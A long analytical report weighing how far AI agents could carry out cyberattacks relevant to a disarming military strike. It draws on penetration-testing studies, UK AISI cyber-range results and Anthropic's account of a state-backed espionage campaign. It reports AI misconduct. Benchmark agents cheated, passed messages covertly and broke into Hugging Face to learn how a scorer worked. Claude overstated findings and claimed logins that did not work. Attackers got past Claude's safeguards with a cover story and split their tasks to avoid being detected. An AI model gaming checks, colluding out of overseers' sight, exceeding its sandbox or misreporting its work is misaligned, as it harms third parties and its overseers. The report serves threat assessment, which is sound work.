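The researchers scored each finding for severity and technical difficulty. The better of two ARTEMIS versions submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, and came second overall. Six of the other version's 11 findings were valid, and it beat five of the ten people. Most of the professionals made no false reports. In one case, ARTEMIS treated a normal reply from a web server as proof that a default password had worked, but the server had just sent it back to the login page.

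The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, nearly as much as the $60 an hour the study gives for a professional. The study's headline figure of $18 an hour is for the weaker version.

ARTEMIS's most serious miss involved TinyPilot, a remote-control tool that eight of the ten professionals used to take over Windows machines. ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. But working from the command line helped it break into an old server. The professionals gave up on that server because their browsers would not accept its outdated encryption, while ARTEMIS set its software to ignore the problem. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four of the flaws it had missed, it found all four, which suggests that its main weakness was recognising where to look.

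The best professionals were more likely to use one flaw to get deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. An attacker trying to reach a military command system would need to keep going deeper. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows that an agent could find weaknesses in a large, varied network, but not that it could do so while defenders tried to stop it.

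### Progress in 2026

ARTEMIS ran on models from mid-2025, and some of its weaknesses have since shrunk. In XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview, described in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), the model missed 42% fewer web flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both had the source code. It was also good at choosing what to click on a web page, which might have helped ARTEMIS with TinyPilot.

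Even for flaws visible in the source code, agents did worse without access to the live site than without the code. This is a problem for an attacker who has stolen the code of an isolated military system but cannot interact with the system. Rehearsing on a copy may not solve it, because many flaws come from how an organisation configures and combines its software.

XBOW also tested whether models could tell if a script was safe to run on a live site. On difficult borderline cases, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. An agent that misjudges a script's safety could be detected.

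The most impressive result from 2026 is an attack on Chrome. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW combined three previously unknown flaws to run code on a Windows computer when its user merely loaded a web page. The attack escaped both of Chrome's sandboxes, whereas Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits did not have to escape any. Building it took six days and about $40,000 in usage of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Google fixed the flaws and paid its top reward of $250,000.

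People had a larger role here than on HackerOne. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit, while researchers chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. XBOW had also worked on Chrome for months, and its first complete attack took two months. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the six-day version with the agents, estimates that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. A state could hire people with similar skills, so its opponents would get little protection from the agents' need for some human direction.

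*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that by April 2026 AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. RAND's earlier research had found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking.

### What the beaten targets have in common

The targets on HackerOne and at the university differ from an isolated military network in four main ways:

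| | Web applications (XBOW) | University network (ARTEMIS) | Isolated military network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Open to the internet | Partly open, partly behind a VPN | No direct route from the internet |
| Software | Web applications, new and old | Mostly Unix-based, some Windows and embedded devices | A mix of standard and custom |
| Permission to probe | Yes, within each programme's rules | Yes, with a student account | None |
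| Cost of being noticed | Usually none | Staff approved flagged actions | Could close the route or provoke a crisis |

The Chrome attack fits the same pattern, because the researchers could study the code freely and fail as often as they liked. This kind of exploit can reach a computer behind a firewall if its user browses the web, but a computer with no internet connection never loads the attacker's page.

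Exposure is probably the most important difference, followed by tolerance for failure. A validator makes failed attacks easy to discard, but it doesn't hide them from the target. XBOW limited its agent to about 100 attempts per task to control costs, whereas on a guarded network as few as three attempts might alert the defenders. HackerOne removed XBOW from one programme that banned automatic scanners, but the agent could move on to other targets.

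The type of software matters less than it used to. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular web frameworks, which would make custom military code harder for them to attack. But Ziegler found that Mythos Preview also reasoned well about unusual firmware and embedded systems.

Waisman calls XBOW's targets on HackerOne "hardened", and they were in the sense that thousands of hackers had already had a chance to find the easy flaws. The inside of an isolated network may have had far fewer outside testers, so it could be easier to attack once someone got in. But the HackerOne targets were not hardened in the stricter sense that applies to sensitive military systems.

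### Why ordinary web flaws could still matter

Real intruders often start with ordinary flaws, which is a serious reason not to dismiss these results. Bailey Bickley, who leads work at the US National Security Agency (NSA) on protecting defence companies, says that Chinese hackers' favourite way in is through known, unpatched flaws in systems connected to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* reports that she also said they were getting very good at using AI to find and exploit such flaws at scale.

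The US military depends on about 300,000 companies, and Bickley says 80% are small businesses, many with few IT staff. They include transport companies and the foreign utilities and telecoms firms that serve American bases overseas. In a year-long Pentagon pilot on HackerOne, hackers submitted 1,015 reports about 41 contractors, and 401 proved valid, nearly ten per contractor, according to PubKGroup's *Defense Completes First Year-Long Contractor Bug-Hunting Session*.

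The NSA offers contractors free tests with NodeZero, an automated tool from Horizon3.ai. In its first year, the programme tested 200 contractors and found 50,000 vulnerabilities. At one research company, NodeZero took five minutes to reach over three million files, some with very sensitive information about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. Across Horizon3.ai's tests, the median time to take over a company's central system for managing accounts and computers was 13 minutes. Most stolen logins did not require exploiting a software flaw.

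These numbers are alarming, but they are better evidence of weak contractor networks than of AI's skill at hacking. In August 2025, Horizon3.ai and the NSA were still exploring how to add AI agents to the programme. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* describes the service as a way for small businesses to test their internal networks, so many of the tests probably began with NodeZero already inside the network. More capable agents would presumably compromise such networks even more easily.

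Information is probably the most valuable thing an attacker could get from a contractor for a disarming strike. Stolen designs might help the attacker detect submarines, and a contractor's network may hold the source code of military software. Attacks on transport and telecoms companies could slow a military build-up, but they would do much less to stop a missile crew or a submarine already on patrol from retaliating. An attacker could get into an isolated network through a supplier that delivers software updates to it, but none of these tests required an agent to do that.

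## How often does AI take over a whole network in tests?

On the hardest test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the two strongest models it tried succeeded in all 23 runs that finished. In April 2026, the best model had completed a much easier network in only 3 of 10 runs. These tests measure how well AI can use one weakness to get deeper into a network, which ARTEMIS did badly. They are some of the best evidence on whether AI can carry out a long attack reliably, although no defenders were fighting back in any of them.

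### How the tests work

A cyber range is a simulated network built for testing attacks. AISI gives a model a goal, a connection to the network and a set of hacking tools, then leaves it to work alone.

The first range to attract wide attention, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. The model has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to scan the network, exploit flaws, steal logins, use them to move from one machine to the next, and take a program apart to learn how it works.

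The model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. It works from a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many hacking tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, and the software condenses the record of earlier work when it gets too long for the model to handle.

AISI reports how many runs reach the end of the chain and how many steps the model completes on average. The average matters because a model that stalls near the end may need only a little human help to finish.

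The early ranges were easy in several ways. AISI had built a route through them, so a successful attack was always possible. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the ranges also lacked active defenders and common security tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

### From 3 runs in 10 to every run

| Range | Model | Results published | Runs completed |
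|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
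| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs completed every step, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, well short of taking over the network.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. It is the closest of the three ranges to sabotage. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that the newer version had finished the range three times in ten, which shows that a model can sometimes complete such an attack when nobody is defending the network.

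### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no route through it, so the models had to find their own. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the test network in AISI's technical report. The network has three sections, for corporate work, management and research. Each has its own installation of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage accounts and computers, so control of one section does not by itself give control of the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, which makes their logins harder to steal. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic,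 and security software on the machines automatically looks for malicious activity.

The models started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but they had no network login. Their goal was to take control of the Windows computers in the research section by recovering the "hash" of the main administrator's password. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. Windows often accepts it in place of the password, so an attacker who has it can usually act as the administrator.

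AISI gave the models this goal and no other guidance. The models came up with ideas about how the protected services might fail, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on knowledge of Windows internals, network protocols and cryptography. AISI had never seen models do this kind of original research in its ranges. In the earlier ranges, a model could succeed by recognising a known type of weakness and applying a known technique.

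GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000 in total. Its median run used 73 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on the easier ranges, so a bigger token budget does not explain the improvement.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months AISI had spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to pass a test with the time to build one, which doesn't show how long human hackers would have needed. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

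### The conditions of the test

Three conditions matter most for interpreting these results.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. The models were tested with their safeguards off. OpenAI normally trains its models to refuse many hacking requests and filters their use, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack. But testing without safeguards is the right way to judge what a state could do, since a state could remove them from its own models or stolen ones.

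The network's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or would have responded to an alarm by cutting off a machine or changing a password. AISI's results therefore don't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network, which are the fourth and fifth steps of a disarming strike.

The models also had a better starting position than AISI intended. They were supposed to start outside the network and first break into its outward-facing machines. But a mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as coming from inside, so they could directly reach protected internal services, including the servers that control the accounts. AISI says this amounted to starting with a foothold, though still without a login.

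Because of the mistake, Zero Energy provides little evidence about breaking into a network from outside, and much more about taking over the rest of it once inside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range, starting some runs outside the network and others from a deliberate foothold. The mistake also suggests that good design reviews don't guarantee a secure network, since specialists built this one with care and it still contained an error that helped the attacker.

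Zorz lists smaller differences from a well-protected real network. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it didn't work well in a simulation. The machines also lacked the latest security updates, since their patches dated from before September. Both may have made the attack easier. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. For an attack on an isolated military network, the lack of cloud services makes the test network more realistic.

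### What AISI and the NCSC concluded

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could each improve the results, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Some evidence suggests that human help makes a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, but XBOW's researchers used the same model to build their attack on Chrome. In RAND's tests, Sperisen and colleagues also saw a model take advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

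AISI also thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the company's top category of cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence that Astra meets the second criterion.

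Other testers have found the models less effective against the best-protected systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones. Irregular and AISI probably disagree less than they seem to, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. Zero Energy had stronger controls than many companies do, but it lacked the active defenders that a sensitive military system would have.

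The NCSC's conclusions are more cautious than the title of its article, which describes "a major step change". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency's warning that the results are not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards. It expects that defenders could usually detect such attacks, and that open-weight models will reach a similar level during 2027. It advises organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours instead of days.

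Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that in early November British officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is weak evidence about the newest models, which had only just become available or were still unreleased. It does show that strong test results don't immediately lead to more successful attacks.

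### Is AI still too unreliable?

A common objection to claims about AI hacking was that models did well on single tasks but failed when they had to combine many. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that could write code or analyse a network, but went wrong when they had to follow a branching plan or recover from their own mistakes.

A small chance of failure at each step becomes a large chance of failure over a long attack. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each step and can't retry, its chance of completing all 32 steps is 0.95^32, or about 19%. To succeed in 3 runs out of 10, it would need to complete each step about 96% of the time, and for 6 out of 10, about 98%. This is a simplification, because some steps are much harder than others and models usually can retry. But it helps explain how a modest improvement in a model can greatly increase the number of successful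 attacks.

Zero Energy is strong evidence against the objection in its old form. The two Astra models completed a long attack that nobody had laid out for them, and they recovered from enough of their mistakes to succeed every time. The 3-in-10 result from April is now far below the state of the art. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also shows how quickly the success rate on one network can go from zero to 100%. If today's models fail against a harder network, later models may soon succeed.

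Still, AISI counted a run as successful if the model eventually reached the goal, however many attempts failed along the way. The runs lasted many hours and involved repeated experiments, so they almost certainly included plenty of failures. Alert defenders might have ended the attack after any of them. An intruder who can retry after a mistake doesn't need a high success rate. With a 3-in-10 chance per attempt and unlimited retries, an attacker would succeed after about three or four attempts on average.

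For a disarming strike, it would therefore be more useful to know how often a model succeeds without being noticed. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score for evading detection rose much less, from 51% to 52%. A military attacker might find that the newer model took over more networks but set off nearly as many alarms.

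Run times also vary a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third as long as its median run. This variation would matter to an attacker who had to take over a network at a fixed hour, but not to one who broke in months before a war and waited.

### Why success on one network may not carry over

The 23 successes all came from the same network, with the same software, settings and router mistake. They show that the Astra models can beat Zero Energy very dependably. They are much weaker evidence about a second network, because a model that knows enough to find a route through Zero Energy will probably find one again on the next run. Twelve more runs would not help much with this problem, whereas twelve different networks would. (The number of runs is also too small to establish near-certainty even on this network.)

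The same model's success rate can vary widely between targets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks but never succeeded on Zero Energy. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as it completed Cooling Tower.

Some researchers have started to test models on many more networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that builds test networks automatically by linking known vulnerabilities. The system produced 1,148 networks from 287 attack chains. Models often gained a foothold but then failed to move through the rest of the network. They did better when they were told more about the task, and larger networks took them more work. These networks are simpler than Zero Energy because each follows a single line of known flaws, but their variety makes them a better guide to how often a model would succeed against a network that nobody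 had chosen in advance.

How well the Astra models' methods would work on other networks depends on what they exploited. An attacker could use a weakness in Windows or Active Directory itself against a very large number of organisations, but a method that relied on the router's settings would work only where somebody had made a similar mistake.

An attacker could also try to solve the problem by building its own range, a copy of a military network. At $168 a run, a state could rehearse an attack there thousands of times and keep only the methods that worked every time and set off no alarms. But even a small error in the copy could make the rehearsal misleading. In Zero Energy, one wrong router setting changed which machines the models could reach.

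## What does Anthropic's 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign prove?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Unlike the network owners in the tests, these organisations had not agreed to be attacked. The case is fairly good evidence that AI can do most of the hands-on work in an espionage campaign, although outsiders cannot check many of the details. It is much weaker evidence about a disarming strike, because the hackers stole data, failed against most of their targets and relied on a company that could watch them.

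### How Anthropic found the campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. Its targets, which Anthropic did not name, were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating its extent, while banning accounts as it found them, warning the affected organisations and contacting the authorities.

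Logan Graham, whose team at Anthropic tests AI models for dangerous abilities, testified at a hearing in December 2025 that an automated system had raised the alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The hackers had tried to avoid detection by hiding their location behind a network of computers they controlled and spreading the work over many accounts so that each one's activity looked harmless. They also told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing its clients' defences.

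The hackers controlled Claude through their own program, or framework, which broke each attack into small tasks such as scanning for flaws or trying a password. The framework gave each task to a copy of Claude, tracked the results and controlled when the next stage began. Claude ran its hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

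### What Claude did and what people decided

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | Claude's work | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks, services and login systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the step from testing to a real break-in |
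| Moving deeper | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Authorised the use of stolen logins and access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage of the attack | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

In one example, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider make a company's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Such a flaw is useful because the server can often reach internal systems that the outsider cannot. Claude wrote an exploit and used it to make the server contact a machine the hackers controlled, which confirmed that the exploit worked. After a person read Claude's report and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to gain a foothold. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two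 to ten minutes.

In another example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours inside a database. It copied account details, identified the most powerful accounts, created a hidden account for later use and sorted through what it had taken. The human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and choosing what to keep.

Anthropic's shorter post of the same title estimates that people made four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. It also calls the operation an attack "without substantial human intervention", which overstates the AI's independence, because people chose the targets, built the framework and approved each break-in. The title of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses a better description, "AI-assisted, partially autonomous".

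### Results, tools and errors

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, though it says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. If a handful means three to five, the hackers breached 10–17% of their roughly 30 targets. Some accounts have exaggerated the number of breaches. CyberScoop's article, for example, begins by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

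The low success rate is weak evidence of how good Claude was at hacking. Anthropic cut the campaign short, so some attacks might have succeeded with more time. The company could also confirm only what it found in its own records and investigation, and the group may have used other tools that left no trace there.

The hackers relied overwhelmingly on established open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Their custom software mostly connected these tools to Claude. Claude did write exploits for particular targets, but Graham testified that the campaign involved no fundamentally new attack techniques, and Anthropic does not mention any zero-days. So the campaign is better evidence of the speed and scale of attacks than of their sophistication. Claude Mythos Preview's exploits are stronger evidence of sophistication, but they came seven months later, in controlled tests.

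Claude also made serious mistakes. It frequently overstated its findings, sometimes claimed to have logins that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

That obstacle has since become smaller. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. OpenAI's Astra models have since carried out such an attack on the Zero Energy test network. Automatic checks, such as XBOW's validators, can also catch some false claims. GTG-1002's framework already checked exploits automatically by testing whether the server contacted the hackers' machine. It is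 harder to check automatically whether a stolen document is important.

Anthropic's post originally claimed that the AI made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing each request by hand, but any automated program can work that fast.

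### Can outsiders check the account?

The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that other organisations can look for in their own records, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the fingerprints of their files. Murray, a computer security researcher, explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) that without indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. Indicators would also have let independent investigators check Anthropic's account. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database.

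Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This sharing may have helped the recipients protect themselves, but it did little to help outsiders check Anthropic's account.

Some critics suspected that the report was a marketing exercise. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic does have an interest in the story, because it sells AI for cyber defence and the report urges security teams to adopt such tools. Graham also used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would help American AI companies stay ahead. But Anthropic also had to admit that hackers had fooled its model with a simple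 cover story and used its product for up to two weeks before the company noticed. A company inventing an advertisement would probably have left out those failures and Claude's false claims.

Another objection was that the story seemed too good to be true. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else can, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. That doubt was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now, but even then, Anthropic was describing a system that often failed and that did small tasks with familiar tools while people checked the results. ARTEMIS did similar work on a university network with models from mid-2025.

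The attribution to China is plausible but difficult to verify. Klein pointed to infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations, and to targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. This schedule suggests where they were, but it doesn't show who employed them, and a careful impostor could copy it. Klein said that Anthropic had further evidence it could not disclose.

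Later references to the campaign add little independent support. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry on it, but the details come almost entirely from Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper from August 2026, says the campaign "marked a qualitative change" in cyber offence, but cites Anthropic's report as its evidence. MITRE describes the hackers as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic initially said with high confidence that the group was state-sponsored, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls it "suspected state-sponsored". The company did not explain the weaker wording, which may just be a matter of style.

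The best support for the 2025 account is indirect. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that every type of attacker it had investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, was now using the method it had described in 2025. This time it published indicators for some campaigns, and security experts largely welcomed the report (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). These cases make the 2025 account more believable, but they don't confirm its details. They also don't show how common such attacks are, because they are the most notable cases Anthropic found.

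Such campaigns seem to have been fairly rare among ordinary misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% had used it to help move through a network they had already broken into, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

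### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. The request data is good evidence that people weren't directing each step. But the percentage depends heavily on the unit of work, which Anthropic did not define.

If work is measured by the number of actions, scanning thousands of services makes up a large share of it, although scanners did that automatically long before language models existed. If work is measured by time, Anthropic's two examples imply that people did between about 1% and 14% of it. None of these figures seems to include the time people spent building the framework, or the work of any teams that took over the stolen access. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told defenders that outsiders could not know which tasks AI had accelerated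 compared with what standard tools could have done.

The amount of labour saved is more informative. Graham gave a preliminary estimate that one operator had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team, and Klein also estimated about ten. Both work for Anthropic, so their estimates are not independent. But the saving would matter to a state even if the true figure were five.

### What the case adds to the first-strike argument

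The case deserves to be taken seriously mainly because the hackers attacked many organisations in parallel with few staff. Long argued that each military target needs its own preparation, which has made skilled people a major limit on how many targets a state can attack. In GTG-1002's campaign, Claude studied each network separately, wrote exploits for it and tracked its own progress over several days. If AI can do the same against military targets, a state could try to gain access to far more of them in advance.

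The hidden account that Claude created and the apparent handover to other teams suggest a division of labour in which AI breaks into many networks and specialists then concentrate on the few that matter. An attacker preparing a first strike might use such a campaign to gather intelligence from defence contractors, even if AI never accessed a weapon system.

Anthropic warned the affected organisations, but it did not say whether any of them had already noticed the intruders. The case therefore doesn't show that the victims' own defences would have caught the attack.

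### Why stealing data is easier than disarming an opponent

GTG-1002 could benefit from any target it broke into. If it failed against 25 targets and succeeded against five, it would still have five sets of secrets. In a disarming strike, the 25 targets that kept the attacker out could include the forces that would retaliate. The spies also had no timetable, so they could work on one target for days and then try another.

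The targets were also much easier to reach than those of a disarming strike would be. According to MITRE, Claude got into one network by exploiting a flaw in an application open to the internet. Anthropic reported no attacks on weapons, military command systems or networks without an outside connection. The group stole data and did not try to damage anything. Someone with powerful accounts inside a company's network could probably have deleted its databases, so the lack of damage may reflect the hackers' aims more than their abilities.

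False reports like Claude's would be far more dangerous in a disarming strike than in espionage, where trying an invented password would waste a few minutes. If an AI agent wrongly reported that it had disabled an opponent's launch communications, leaders might order an attack on a country that could still retaliate. The attacker would need some way to confirm that the communications were down. The opponent's silence would not be enough, because its crews might be waiting for orders.

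Human approval would also be harder to manage. At four to six decisions per target, an attack on 100 systems would require 400–600 decisions, which people could make over several months of preparation but not in half an hour. Leaders could approve the later steps in advance, but then nobody would review what the AI had found before it acted. They would probably be reluctant to give up that review when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

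### Relying on a company that is watching

Because GTG-1002 relied on Claude, Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions, see which organisations they were attacking and close their accounts. An attacker who relied on a foreign company's model for a disarming strike would have to count on the company not noticing months of preparation and not cutting off access during the attack.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found this choice strange for a state with its own models. She suggested that the hackers wanted Anthropic to catch them, to send Washington a message about what China could do. That seems unlikely, given how much effort they put into hiding. Graham gave a simpler explanation. He testified that they used an American model because it was the best available, and that American limits on chip exports had helped keep it ahead. For spies who could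 open new accounts if Anthropic banned them, better performance may well have been worth the risk.

Relying on Claude Code would make much less sense for a military planner. In July 2026 China's government warned of security risks in older versions of the tool, and Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use it (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*). A government that worries about a backdoor in a programming tool is unlikely to make its war plans depend on it.

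### What changes if a state runs its own model

A state that runs its own model avoids this weakness. No outside company can read its instructions, close its accounts or warn its victims. It also doesn't need to trick the model with a cover story. GTG-1002 had to split its attacks into harmless-looking pieces, so Claude never had the full plan. A state could probably make its own model more effective by giving it the full plan, training it on offensive tasks and letting it practise against copies of the target.

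Running such a model no longer requires a lead in AI. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, so by mid-2026 hackers could probably download a model about as good as the one GTG-1002 used in September 2025 and run it where Anthropic could not see it. Some may have done so already. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that more sophisticated groups may deliberately avoid them. The campaigns that AI companies report therefore probably overrepresent attackers who were willing to use models the companies could monitor.

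Dependence on a foreign service is an even weaker objection when the attacker is the country with the best AI, which is the scenario most writers on first strikes have in mind. If the United States planned such an attack, it could run an American model on its own secure computers.

Graham warned the House Committee on Homeland Security that if China caught up in AI, "we simply won't see the attacks coming." That claim is too strong. Anthropic could not see attacks run on a private model, but the people who run the target network could still notice a strange login or an unexpected connection, as they could before hackers used AI.

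## Which real organisations have other AI-run attacks broken into, and how?

Since GTG-1002's campaign, attackers have used AI agents to break into government bodies in Taiwan and Mexico, financial institutions in South Korea and, apparently, the European Commission. OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. Nearly all the break-ins whose method is public relied on an ordinary security mistake. As far as the public record shows, none of these attacks reached a classified network or a weapon, or caused lasting physical damage.

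| Case | Target | What people did | Known effect | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, December 2025 to January 2026 | Six government bodies | Worked with an AI agent | Stolen data in some cases | Leaked conversations revealed the details |
| AI-developed zero-day, reported May 2026 | Many organisations, in a planned attack | Planned the attack | None known | Google found it, perhaps in time |
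| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An AI company | Started a test, not the attack | Break-in at the company | Attack wound down after about a day |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Government agencies | Chose targets and did some of the hacking | 85 accounts and over 2,500 personnel records | Official warnings from 20 July |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Personnel systems | Not public | Over 10 days of disruption | First signs on 22 October |

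### How much did people direct the attacks?

The Hugging Face break-in involved the least human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some agents had impossible tasks, because not every flaw in the benchmark can be exploited. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), these agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

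The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed an automated scorer would check the records of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up that check. One agent acted as an organiser and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The attack began on 11 July and wound down the next day, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

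METR had good evidence for this account, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read the material.

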